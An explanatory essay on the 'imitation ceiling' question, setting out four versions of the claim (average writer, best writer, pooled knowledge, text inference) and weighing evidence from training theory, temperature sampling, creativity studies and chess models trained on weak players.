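# Can a language model trained on human text exceed its writers? Four versions of the imitation-ceiling claim

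## What could it mean that a model cannot exceed the people it imitates?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build one largely by having it imitate an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and some critics conclude that an imitator cannot exceed what it imitates. The limit they claim is the imitation ceiling, an upper bound on the ability of a model trained to reproduce human text.

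"The people it imitates" could mean the typical writer or the best one. It could also mean all the writers together, with the limit set by everything they know collectively or by everything a perfect reasoner could work out from their text. These limits are far apart, and a result showing that a model exceeds one may not show that it exceeds another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the models learn.

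### How a model learns from text

The longest stage of training is pretraining. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 different tokens, and a modern model trains on trillions of tokens of text. Most of this text comes from the web. In Dolma, one of the few training collections open to inspection, pages archived by the nonprofit Common Crawl make up about 85% of the three trillion tokens.

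The network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The penalty for each prediction, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next in the training text, so it is 0.82 if that word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty across the whole corpus. To generate text, the model draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again.

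This penalty does not reward truth. If seven writers in ten continue a sentence with the same mistake, the best prediction gives that mistake a probability of 70%. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that a network flexible enough to represent any function reaches the lowest possible loss when its predictions match, for each context, the proportions in which tokens follow it in the training data. This falls short of proving that a ceiling exists, because a long passage rarely occurs twice and a new question has no recorded continuations to copy. In those cases, the network's predictions depend on how it generalises, and much of the dispute is about them.

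A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues documents, so given an exam question, it may answer it or write five more. Continuing a document well can still be difficult. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, where a good continuation depends on the procedure for long multiplication. The paper also describes how earlier researchers turned a base model into a rough assistant with a prompt alone. They placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

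Temperature, written τ, is a setting for the drawing step. The network produces a raw score for each token, and these scores are divided by τ before they are converted to probabilities. Setting τ to 1 changes nothing. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, τ = 0.1 raises it to 95%, and τ = 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Lowering the temperature adds no knowledge to the network, but the output no longer matches the spread of human answers, because a continuation that fewer than half the writers would choose can come out nearly every time.

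Temperature acts on each token separately, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from favouring the most probable whole answer. Suppose a model opens with "Yes" 40% of the time and always finishes that answer the same way, and opens with "No" 60% of the time but then finishes in one of six equally likely ways. The most probable complete answer is the "Yes" one, at 40% against 10% for each "No" answer. Sampling at a very low temperature still produces a "No" answer, because the first word is chosen only by its own probability. A model's most probable answer can therefore differ from the one it gives at low temperature, and longer answers leave more room for the difference.

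Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning and preference alignment. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people mark which of two responses they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic checker such as a test suite or a proof verifier accepts or rejects the result, and training strengthens whatever led to acceptance.

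### Four places to put the ceiling

Suppose we have m writers and a set of questions with known answers. Let eᵢ(q) be writer i's expected error on question q, and let E denote the average over all the questions. Let r(q) be the expected error of an ideal reasoner whose only information is the whole corpus. An upper limit on ability is a lower limit on error, so each version of the claim can be stated as a minimum error for the model.

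| Version | Lowest error the model can reach | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Average-writer ceiling | (1/m) Σᵢ E[eᵢ(q)] | the mean, over writers, of each writer's expected error |
| Best-writer ceiling | minᵢ E[eᵢ(q)] | the lowest expected error of any one writer |
| Pooled-knowledge ceiling | E[minᵢ eᵢ(q)] | the expected value of the lowest error on each question |
| Text-inference ceiling | E[r(q)] | the expected error of the ideal reasoner |

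The best-writer and pooled-knowledge formulas contain the same symbols in a different order. The best-writer ceiling uses one person for the entire exam, while the pooled-knowledge ceiling uses the best person for each question, so its error is never higher. The best writer's error is never higher than the average writer's. The text-inference ceiling has no fixed place in this ranking.

The error eᵢ(q) is an expected error, the average a writer would make over many tries, so that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge. If twenty people answer a true-or-false question by tossing coins, at least one of them will almost certainly be right. If the formula used the best of their actual answers, the group would appear to know the answer to almost every such question.

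*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives four criteria for calling a model superhuman, each a level of squared error that the model must match or beat. Squared error is the difference between an answer and the truth, multiplied by itself. The "weak" criterion is the average error of the humans, which corresponds to the average-writer ceiling. The "strong" criterion is the error of the best human, which corresponds to the best-writer ceiling. The "super-strong" criterion is the error of the best human on each question. It corresponds to the pooled-knowledge ceiling, although it is calculated from actual answers and so includes lucky guesses. None of the criteria corresponds to the ideal reader of the corpus.

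The remaining version, "medium", matches none of the ceilings. It averages everyone's answers and measures how far the result is from the truth. Medium is always at least as demanding as weak, because the average squared error of a group equals the squared error of its mean answer plus the spread of the answers around that mean. But as Cunningham notes, either medium or strong can be the more demanding. Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long, and two people guess 90 and 110. Their mean is exactly right, while each guess has a squared error of 100, so the crowd beats its best member. If they guess 100 and 120 instead, the mean is 110, with a squared error of 100, and the crowd does worse than the better guesser, who is exactly right.

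The guesses of 90 and 110 also count against Cunningham's further remark that super-strong performance would need something beyond noise reduction and combined expertise. Neither person gave the right length, but the average of their guesses was correct. So averaging can pass even the super-strong test when there are few writers and the answers are numerical. The advantage shrinks in a large crowd, where somebody's guess is usually close to the truth anyway. The crowd's mean is better treated as one way a model might exceed a ceiling than as a separate ceiling.

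*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures performance by rewards instead of errors. It defines transcendence as a trained model scoring higher than the best of the experts who generated its data. Such a model has exceeded the best-writer ceiling, but may or may not have exceeded the pooled-knowledge ceiling.

### Three writers and ten questions

Suppose three people, A, B and C, write everything a model learns from. Each takes an exam with three questions on law, three on chemistry, three on history and one that requires both a legal fact and a chemical fact. The tenth question might ask whether a shop may sell a certain solvent. A knows that the law bans any product that gives off a particular gas when heated, and B knows that this solvent gives off that gas, but none of the three knows both facts.

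| Writer | Law (3) | Chemistry (3) | History (3) | Law with chemistry (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The average-writer ceiling is 5, the mean of the three totals. The best-writer ceiling is 6, C's score. For each of the first nine questions, at least one writer knows the answer, so the pooled-knowledge ceiling is 9. If the text contains all the relevant facts, an ideal reasoner can also answer the tenth question by combining A's fact with B's, so the text-inference ceiling is 10.

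A model that scores 7 on this exam has therefore done better than everyone it learned from, even though at least one of them already knew each answer it got right. Most of the confusion over the word "superhuman" comes from failing to distinguish outscoring every writer from knowing something none of them knew. The pooled score also depends on A, who has the lowest total of the three but is the only one to get all the law questions right. Dropping A from the training text would raise the average-writer ceiling to 5.5 but could lower the pooled-knowledge ceiling.

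When answers are simply right or wrong, the nearest thing to a mean answer is a majority vote. The vote is correct only when at least two of the three writers are, so it loses any right answer that only one of them knows. Depending on where the writers' right answers overlap, it would score 4, 5 or 6, which at best ties with C.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a real-life version of the tenth question, in which a cryptographer and a lawyer reason together about the legality of an algorithmic embargo. The researchers also built an artificial version for experiments, with queries that join two facts held by different simulated experts. The real-life example shows a limit of the pooled-knowledge definition, which counts only what people can answer separately. A and B would quickly answer the tenth question if they worked together. A score of 10 therefore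 exceeds what people can achieve separately, but a well-chosen committee could match it.

The ideal reasoner scores 10 only if the writers wrote down what they know, and people know a great deal that they never write down. Suppose B's one correct law answer is to a question that C also gets right. Then there is a law question that only A can answer. If A never wrote down the fact behind it, the fact can't be inferred from the rest of the text, and the tenth question depends on the same fact, then the text-inference ceiling drops to 8. The three people can still answer nine questions between them, so the ceiling that sounds the most generous is now lower than what the writers collectively know.

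Cunningham derives a general form of this in a simple mathematical model where a person and a computer reason in the same way. When the person records only some of what they observed, the computer matches them on the recorded questions and does worse, on average, on the rest. But a computer can sometimes recover unwritten knowledge. A radiologist may be unable to explain what makes a scan look suspicious but still label thousands of scans, and a learner could recover the pattern from the labels. Cunningham counts such tacit knowledge among the ways an imitator might outperform the person it imitates, since a computer could search systematically through a pattern that the person can only recognise on sight.

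### Which system, and which of its answers

Even when people mean the same version of the claim, they can misunderstand each other about what the ceiling applies to. It may apply to pretraining alone, or to any system built on a language model. Zhang and colleagues consider only cross-entropy training and set post-training aside. Critics in public debate often do not say which they mean.

The stages of training do not divide neatly into imitation and other methods. Cunningham points out that tuning a model on answers written by paid workers is still imitation, but of a narrower group who may not be experts. Training on people's ratings is different, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is even further from imitation, because a proof verifier, for example, accepts a valid proof whether or not a human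 has written one like it. The training text is also no longer purely human. Anthropic's system card for its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material.

Some researchers think the choice of scope hardly matters, because pretraining fixes the limit for everything that follows. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states, "The true ceiling on model performance is therefore set during pretraining". Its evidence is an experiment in which tuning on just 1,000 examples brought a model up to the reasoning performance of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. It argues that so few examples could hardly have taught the model to reason, so the ability must already have been there. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but it doesn't show that a long course of a different kind of training could add nothing. *Physics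 of Language Models* (2026) takes a more qualified position: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly sharpens reasoning that the base model already has, but prolonged training of this kind can expand it. The same work describes a model that learned only from error-free solutions and could not then pick up error correction in a short later stage. It needed further training about as long as pretraining. This suggests that the amount of training matters more than the stage at which it happens.

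The other ambiguity is between what a model has learned and what it shows by default. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, sampling or further training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates elicitation from capability creation by whether a method makes behaviours within the base model's reach more reliable or extends that reach. The gap between what a model has learned and what it shows varies with the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models of similar training compute. The base models were close on tests that mainly need knowledge, but well behind on hard mathematics and on following instructions. A critic who tests a base model's mathematics with a single plain question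 may be measuring what it does by default more than what it has learned.

Suppose that, in the exam example, A did write down the law fact that only A knows, and a base model reproduces the three writers in equal proportions. Asked once at τ = 1, the model gives A's correct answer one time in three. Asked ten times, it has a 98% chance of giving that answer at least once. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the same pattern in real models, where those trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but the advantage often disappears when both get enough attempts.

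Repeated attempts can make a model look more capable than it is, however. Somebody still has to pick the right answer out of the ten, and on a four-option question, blind guessing will produce the right option within ten tries 94% of the time. A ceiling on what a model has learned is therefore harder to test than a ceiling on what it shows, because one wrong answer proves little about what it has learned and one right answer among many attempts may prove just as little.

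## Does training on everyone's text hold a model to the level of the average writer?

The case for the average-writer ceiling rests on a few lines of algebra. Suppose k people wrote the training text, and each is equally likely to be the one answering any given question. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that writer i gives answer y to question x. The answers in the text then follow the mixture of writers:

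f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

A perfectly trained network matches these proportions, so it reproduces f̄. Now let r(x,y) be the mark that answer y earns. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected mark on the question is

Σ_y f̄(y|x) r(x,y) = (1/k) Σᵢ [Σ_y fᵢ(y|x) r(x,y)]

The expression in square brackets is writer i's own expected mark, so the model's expected mark is the mean of the writers' expected marks. The same holds for a whole exam. A model trained on the three writers in the earlier example would average 5 out of 10.

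A model of this kind never outperforms its best writer, because a mean can't be larger than the largest number in it. Zhang and colleagues state this as Proposition 1. They assume unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, so a bigger network or more text from the same people wouldn't help. By the same algebra, the model can't do worse than the average writer.

Writing one token at a time makes no difference. If an answer opens with a phrase that A often uses and C never does, the model's next prediction shifts towards what A would write and away from what C would write. Multiplying these predictions together gives exactly the mixture over whole answers. The model's output is therefore distributed as if someone had picked a writer at random and let that writer finish, so the model doesn't blend everybody's essays into one average essay.

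### Who is likely to have written this?

Equal weighting is the assumption that fails. A page about crystal structures probably came from somebody who knows some crystallography, and a network that ignored this would predict the next word badly. The mixture it learns is really

f̄(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) fᵢ(y|x)

where wᵢ(x) is the probability that writer i is the author, given the context x.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 writers are specialists who answer questions in their field correctly 90% of the time, and the other 990 are right 20% of the time. A model that weighted all the writers equally would be right 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 20% of the time, or 20.7%. If the specialists write 80% of the text on their subject, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% of the time, or 76%. Each specialist would have to write about 400 times as much on the subject as each of the others, which is plausible because most people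 never write about a subject like crystallography.

The gains add up across subjects. Suppose each of ten fields has its own ten specialists, who are right 20% of the time outside their field. No writer scores above 27% on an exam covering all ten fields, but the model scores 76% at temperature 1. Proposition 1 therefore depends on equal weighting, just as the average-writer ceiling does. Zhang and colleagues remark that unequal weighting might make transcendence possible, but leave the analysis to future work. Their results on beating the best writer, including a theorem about specialists, rely on lowering the temperature.

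Cunningham observes that chatbots answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, because those are the people who write about water and insects. They also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. In October 2023, GPT-4 answered a question about the characteristics of Virgos with a straightforward list of traits.

Weighting by context can thus make a model worse than the average person when the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as examples. To reverse the earlier numbers, suppose 990 people are right 90% of the time and ten enthusiasts are right 20% of the time. The average writer scores 89.3%, but if the enthusiasts write 80% of the text, the model scores 34%. A model that imitates whoever is likely to be writing can therefore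 score above or below the average writer.

The prompt is part of the context, so a user can shift the weights too. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, the Decision Transformer, which learned by predicting sequences of play labelled with their results. Prompting it with a high result could produce better play than the best example in its training data.

### Cropley's limit of 0.25

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, gives a different argument for a similar ceiling. In "The Cat Sat on the …?" (2025), Cropley argues that a language model's creativity can't exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A University of South Australia press release (2025) quotes Cropley as saying this capacity is "capped at the level of an average human".

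Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains Cropley's reasoning. Creative work has to be both effective, meaning that it suits its purpose, and novel. Cropley scores creativity as the product of the two, C = E × N. A model produces effective text by choosing probable words. "Mat" is a good ending for "The cat sat on the", but everyone expects it, while "red wrench" is surprising and makes little sense. Cropley therefore treats novelty as the inverse of effectiveness, using a linear approximation that amounts to N = 1 − E. Creativity is then E(1 − E), which peaks at 0.25 when E = 0.5. Cropley places that value at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work.

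The arithmetic is right, but the limit comes entirely from the assumption that N = 1 − E. Suppose the cat could sit in twenty equally good places, and the model gives each a probability of 5%. If probability measures effectiveness, each ending is only 5% effective, although all twenty make sense. An ending's probability depends on the number of good alternatives as well as on how good the ending is.

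According to Dolan, Cropley's analysis concerns the creative product, not the process behind it. If so, the same poem should get the same score whoever wrote it. But a language model assigns probabilities to the words of human poems too. If those probabilities measure effectiveness, no human poem can score above 0.25 either. If they don't measure it for a human poem, it's hard to see why they would for an identical one from a model.

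The formula makes even less sense for long outputs. A paragraph of 200 tokens, each with a 90% chance of being chosen, has less than a one in a billion chance of appearing as a whole, even though every token is predictable. The formula would therefore give the paragraph almost total novelty and almost no effectiveness, however good the writing is. Applying the formula to each token instead misses novelty that lies in the combination. For example, a detective story in which the murder weapon is an icicle may have an unusual plot, but "melted" is a likely word once the story has introduced the icicle.

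There is some experimental evidence against equating improbable words with novelty. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) had a model write stories at different temperatures and found only a weak correlation between temperature and novelty.

Post-training weakens the argument further, because once developers have trained a model on ratings or checked results, a token's probability no longer reflects how often people would write it. Training that rewards unusual but good answers makes those answers probable. Dolan notes that Cropley's analysis assumes standard ways of choosing tokens and doesn't cover every kind of prompting or human editing.

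Two experiments with further training address the claim that models can't reach a professional standard. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared models with writers from leading creative writing programmes. The task was to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style and voice of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Nobel laureates. Readers preferred the output of models trained on books. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which 28 writers and 131 lay judges assessed excerpts without knowing which were written by humans. It reports that models produced expert-level writing after further training on high-quality books.

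These models still sampled each token from a probability distribution, so by Cropley's argument they should have stayed at amateur level. The mixture account explains the result better, because training on a celebrated author's books gives that author more weight in the mixture. But the excerpts were short and in somebody else's style, and a model that can write them may not be able to invent a style of that quality.

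### Tests against average people and the best people

Psychologists have compared models and people on tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave 256 people thirty seconds each to think of creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Three chatbots did the same task in 11 sessions each. Six raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing that some came from machines. The chatbots averaged 2.91 and the people 2.47. When the researchers counted only the best idea for each object, the chatbots averaged 3.61 and the people 3.18.

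The researchers also looked for the highest score on each object, once by ratings and once by a computer's measure of how far the idea was from the object in meaning. People had the highest score in six of the eight cases. The difference in group size weakens this as evidence of human superiority, because there were 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions. The best of 256 attempts will usually beat the best of 33, even if both groups are equally able.

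Thirty seconds is also very little time for a person. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* describes a replication that changed the time limit and the instructions. The chatbots still scored higher on average, but their lead on best ideas was no longer statistically significant.

Much of the later research uses the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance in meaning between its words. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it. But none of the models tested, including those released as late as June 2025, beat the average of the top half of people.

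If scores follow a bell curve, the average for the top half of people is near the 79th percentile. At a high temperature, GPT-4's mean score was higher than the scores of 72% of people, which is well above the overall average but below the average for the top half.

In other large comparisons, the top human scores are also higher than the top model scores, though models don't always beat the average person. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) used the same task. According to the HKU Bulletin (2026), a University of Hong Kong publication, the study compared 10,000 people with 200,000 model responses, and both averaged about 79 out of 100. An earlier version of the research, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, found that people were ahead at the top. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) used a different word-association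 test and reports no significant difference between leading models and the general public. The best human score was 0.8501, and the best model score was 0.8251.

Reviews disagree about whether models beat the average person. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, found that models beat average people in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* reports that the advantages seen in individual studies may not hold up when the studies are pooled.

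Researchers have also asked whether scores are still rising. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) compared 14 models with human scores and found no improvement in two years, according to the University of Essex's summary, *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (2025). *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models, including some from 2026, and found that larger models scored higher but the gains shrank with size. An imitation ceiling could produce this pattern, but Zhuo and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including a shortage of new public text, network designs that use only part of the model at a time, and post-training. They compared the models only with the average person, so their data can't show whether the newest ones have reached the top half.

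These experiments are indirect evidence about the average-writer ceiling, because the ceiling concerns the typical writer of the training text and the people tested are mostly online volunteers or paid participants. Journalists, novelists and encyclopedia editors wrote much of that text, and they may well do better than the participants. A model could beat the average participant and still be below the average writer of its training text. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared haikus and film synopses, and the human writing scored higher than GPT-4's on a measure of how widely a text ranges in meaning. The researchers think those human writers were probably more skilled than the general population.

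*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) also points out that a program that picks words at random can score as high as strong language models on the word-list task, because the task rewards distance in meaning and ignores whether the words are useful. A model that falls short of the best people on this task may have been choosing words differently, so its score is poor evidence of a limit on its ability.

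### Sameness is a different defect

Models' word lists overlap far more than people's do. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of the lists from GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%. Neuroscience News describes research by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that found this sameness across different families of models, so switching to another developer's chatbot may not add much variety.

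This repetition is evidence against the premise of the average-writer argument. A model that reproduced the mixture of writers at a temperature of 1 would vary about as much as the writers do, and it's hard to imagine nine out of ten writers in any population putting "ocean" on the list. Post-training may be part of the cause. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite research suggesting that efforts to improve models' answers and align them with people's wishes can reduce variety. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports a related difference in literary work.

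A model's answers can all be alike without being mediocre. Sameness and mediocrity are easy to confuse, partly because both make a chatbot's writing dull after a while. Suppose a model answers every request for a story with the same excellent one. Each user would think the model better than the average writer, but a magazine that received 500 submissions from it would have only one story to print. Five hundred average writers would send 500 different stories, most of them mediocre. When a question has a single right answer, giving the same answer every time isn't a defect. The ceilings are limits on expected error for each question, so they don't depend on how similar the answers are to one another.

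The sameness of a model's answers affects how it compares with the best people. In Koivisto and Grassini's experiment, the average distance in meaning between object and idea varied about twice as much among people as among chatbot sessions. A group with a lower average can still contain the highest scores if its members differ enough. Sameness also makes it less useful to ask a model again, because similar answers add little to the first.

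## Can an imitator outperform the best writer it learned from?

When sampled at a temperature of 1, a model that reproduces an equal mixture of its writers can't beat the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Two arguments suggest that an imitator can still outperform its best writer. One is that lowering the temperature removes mistakes that the writers don't share. The other is that predicting what people will write can take more ability than writing it.

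### Removing mistakes by lowering the temperature

Suppose many people answer a question that has 51 possible one-word answers. Each person is right 20% of the time, and the mistakes fall evenly on the 50 wrong answers, so each of those gets 1.6%. Sampling at temperature τ amounts to raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 the power is 2, and the right answer's share becomes

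0.2² / (0.2² + 50 × 0.016²) = 0.04 / 0.0528 ≈ 76%

The model is now right far more often than any writer it learned from. This requires no extra knowledge, because the writers give the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ), where f̂ is the trained model, fᵢ is expert i, and R is the expected mark on a set of test questions. They prove in Proposition 2 that a model beats its best expert at every temperature τ below some threshold if and only if its single most probable answers beat that expert. This is because, as τ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most probable answer, so the model's expected mark approaches the mark for that answer. If that limit is above the best expert's mark, the model's expected mark is also above it at temperatures close enough to 0.

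Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, but the winning answer needs only more support than any other answer. In the example, 20% is enough.

Proposition 3 shows that the vote can work with a single voter. Suppose one expert guesses at random a fraction ρ of the time and otherwise gives the right answer. The right answer remains the most probable one as long as ρ is below 1. The people in the example fit this description if they guess about 82% of the time, so a model that learned from only one of them could still get everything right at a low enough temperature. But the result depends on the mistakes being random. Someone who believes that whales are fish will give the same wrong answer every time, and no temperature setting will correct it.

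Proposition 4 covers specialists. Suppose ten experts each know one of ten subjects perfectly and guess on the other nine, and every question has four options. On a chemistry question, the right answer gets 10% of the probability from the chemist and 22.5% from the other nine experts' guesses, for a total of 32.5%. Each wrong answer gets 22.5%. At a low enough temperature, the model picks the right answer in all ten subjects, while each specialist scores 32.5% on the whole exam. Here too the proof assumes that people guess evenly when they don't know. If six of the nine non-chemists share a misconception, the model picks their wrong answer instead, unless the surrounding text gives the chemist more weight.

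Suppose a mistake is shared in the first example, so that 30% of the answers are the same wrong one, 20% are right, and the rest are scattered over the other 49 options.

| Temperature | Right answer, all mistakes scattered | Right answer, one mistake shared | The shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 30% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 16% | 84% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

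When writers share a mistake, lowering the temperature helps at first because it removes the scattered answers, then hurts because the model gives the shared mistake more often. At τ = 0.5, the model beats its writers by ten percentage points, even though its most probable answer is wrong. This is consistent with Proposition 2, which concerns performance at all sufficiently low temperatures.

The model with scattered mistakes may also exceed the pooled-knowledge ceiling, depending on what "right 20% of the time" means. If each person knows a fifth of the answers for certain, a large group together knows nearly all of them, and a model scoring 76% is still below the ceiling. If everyone has a 20% chance on every question, no one is a reliable source for any answer, and the model exceeds the ceiling.

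The effect also appears in generated text. Abreu and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 simulated experts, each with 20% of the facts right, answered over 80% of queries correctly at a temperature of 0. They made the experts' errors independent, but caution that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions as one another.

The arithmetic is less tidy for answers longer than one token. A correct explanation can be worded in thousands of ways, which split the vote between them, and lowering the temperature at each token doesn't hold a vote on whole answers anyway. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the whole-answer version as

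π(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Z(x)

where p(y|x) is the model's probability for the complete answer y, α plays the part of 1/τ, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) directly would require adding up every possible answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* avoids this with a method from statistics called Metropolis-Hastings. A program takes a draft answer, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps either the old or the new version by a rule that favours the more probable one, and repeats the process many times.

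The method required no further training and no checker, and it brought base models close to versions trained with reinforcement learning on a mathematics test. On a programming test, base models using the method outperformed those versions. The base models could therefore produce better answers than they gave by default. But the experiment didn't compare the models with humans, so it can't show whether the improved answers were better than the best writer's.

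### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess allows a cleaner test, because every player has a rating. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. Each model learned only from games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw each game as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, without a picture of the board, the rules or any ratings. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

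The researchers tested temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they didn't exceed their limits, as Proposition 1 predicts. The 1500 model didn't exceed its limit at any temperature.

These ratings came from games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, rather than against people. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated through games against other programs on Lichess. The margins of error for those levels were about 45 to 59 points, too small to explain the 1000 model's gain of more than 400.

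The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model played at a temperature of 0.001. For every position, they compared the model's move with 100 moves drawn at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The lower temperature raised that chance from 37.8% to 39.95% on average. In most positions it made little difference, but in some it added more than five percentage points. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time at the lower temperature, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

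One of the paper's examples shows how a few positions can matter so much. White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every reply except one loses a lot of material. At a temperature of 1, the model sometimes plays a losing reply, while at lower temperatures it plays the one that works. Weak players make many reasonable moves but lose through occasional blunders. If they blunder in different ways, the best move in a critical position can still be the most common one.

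Zhang and colleagues write that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and they describe the effect as "just denoising of errors". A player rated 1500 is an ordinary club player, and every good move the models made was one that weak players also make.

They also ran two smaller tests. In the first, they simulated five experts who sorted data into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong rule. A model trained on the experts' labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. In the second, language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages and did better at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that lowering the temperature removes errors from language, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

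### Why stronger players are harder to beat

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less varied. They think a player rated 1000 plays much like one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but they doubt the same is true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Better players presumably share more of their mistakes, or miss the same good moves, and a vote can't correct either problem.

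To check this, they measured how varied the moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Variety fell as the rating limit rose, as the explanation requires. But most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measurement mainly covers openings and endgames. It also can't separate useful disagreement from disagreement about equally good moves.

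Maia, an older family of chess programs, shows the same pattern over a wider range. Each Maia network was trained to predict the moves of Lichess players in a narrow band of ratings. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the version trained on 1100-rated players to facing "a committee of 1100-rated players". *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that version a rating of 1487 in blitz, a fast form of the game. Lichess reported that every version played above its training level.

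At the top of the range, however, ratings from later play put Maia well below the players it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that each step up in the training players' ratings produced a much smaller step up in Maia's. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of points weaker than they were. The exception was bullet chess, where players have almost no time to think. In Go, programs trained only to imitate top experts and masters reached no higher than the middle of the expert range.

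Jacob and colleagues offer a different explanation, that strong players plan. A network that chooses a move without looking ahead can copy an intuitive move fairly well, but has trouble copying one that a player chose after working through several lines of play. The researchers tested this by adding a search that looks ahead from each position while staying close to the network's original predictions. The search raised accuracy at predicting human moves from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated around 1900. Some versions predicted human moves better than the original network and also won more than 90% of their games against it.

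The planning explanation fits the strongest Maia better than the diversity explanation. If strong players made identical moves, the vote would give no advantage, but an accurate imitator would still play as well as they do. A program rated hundreds of points below them hasn't imitated them accurately. For the 1500 model, both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

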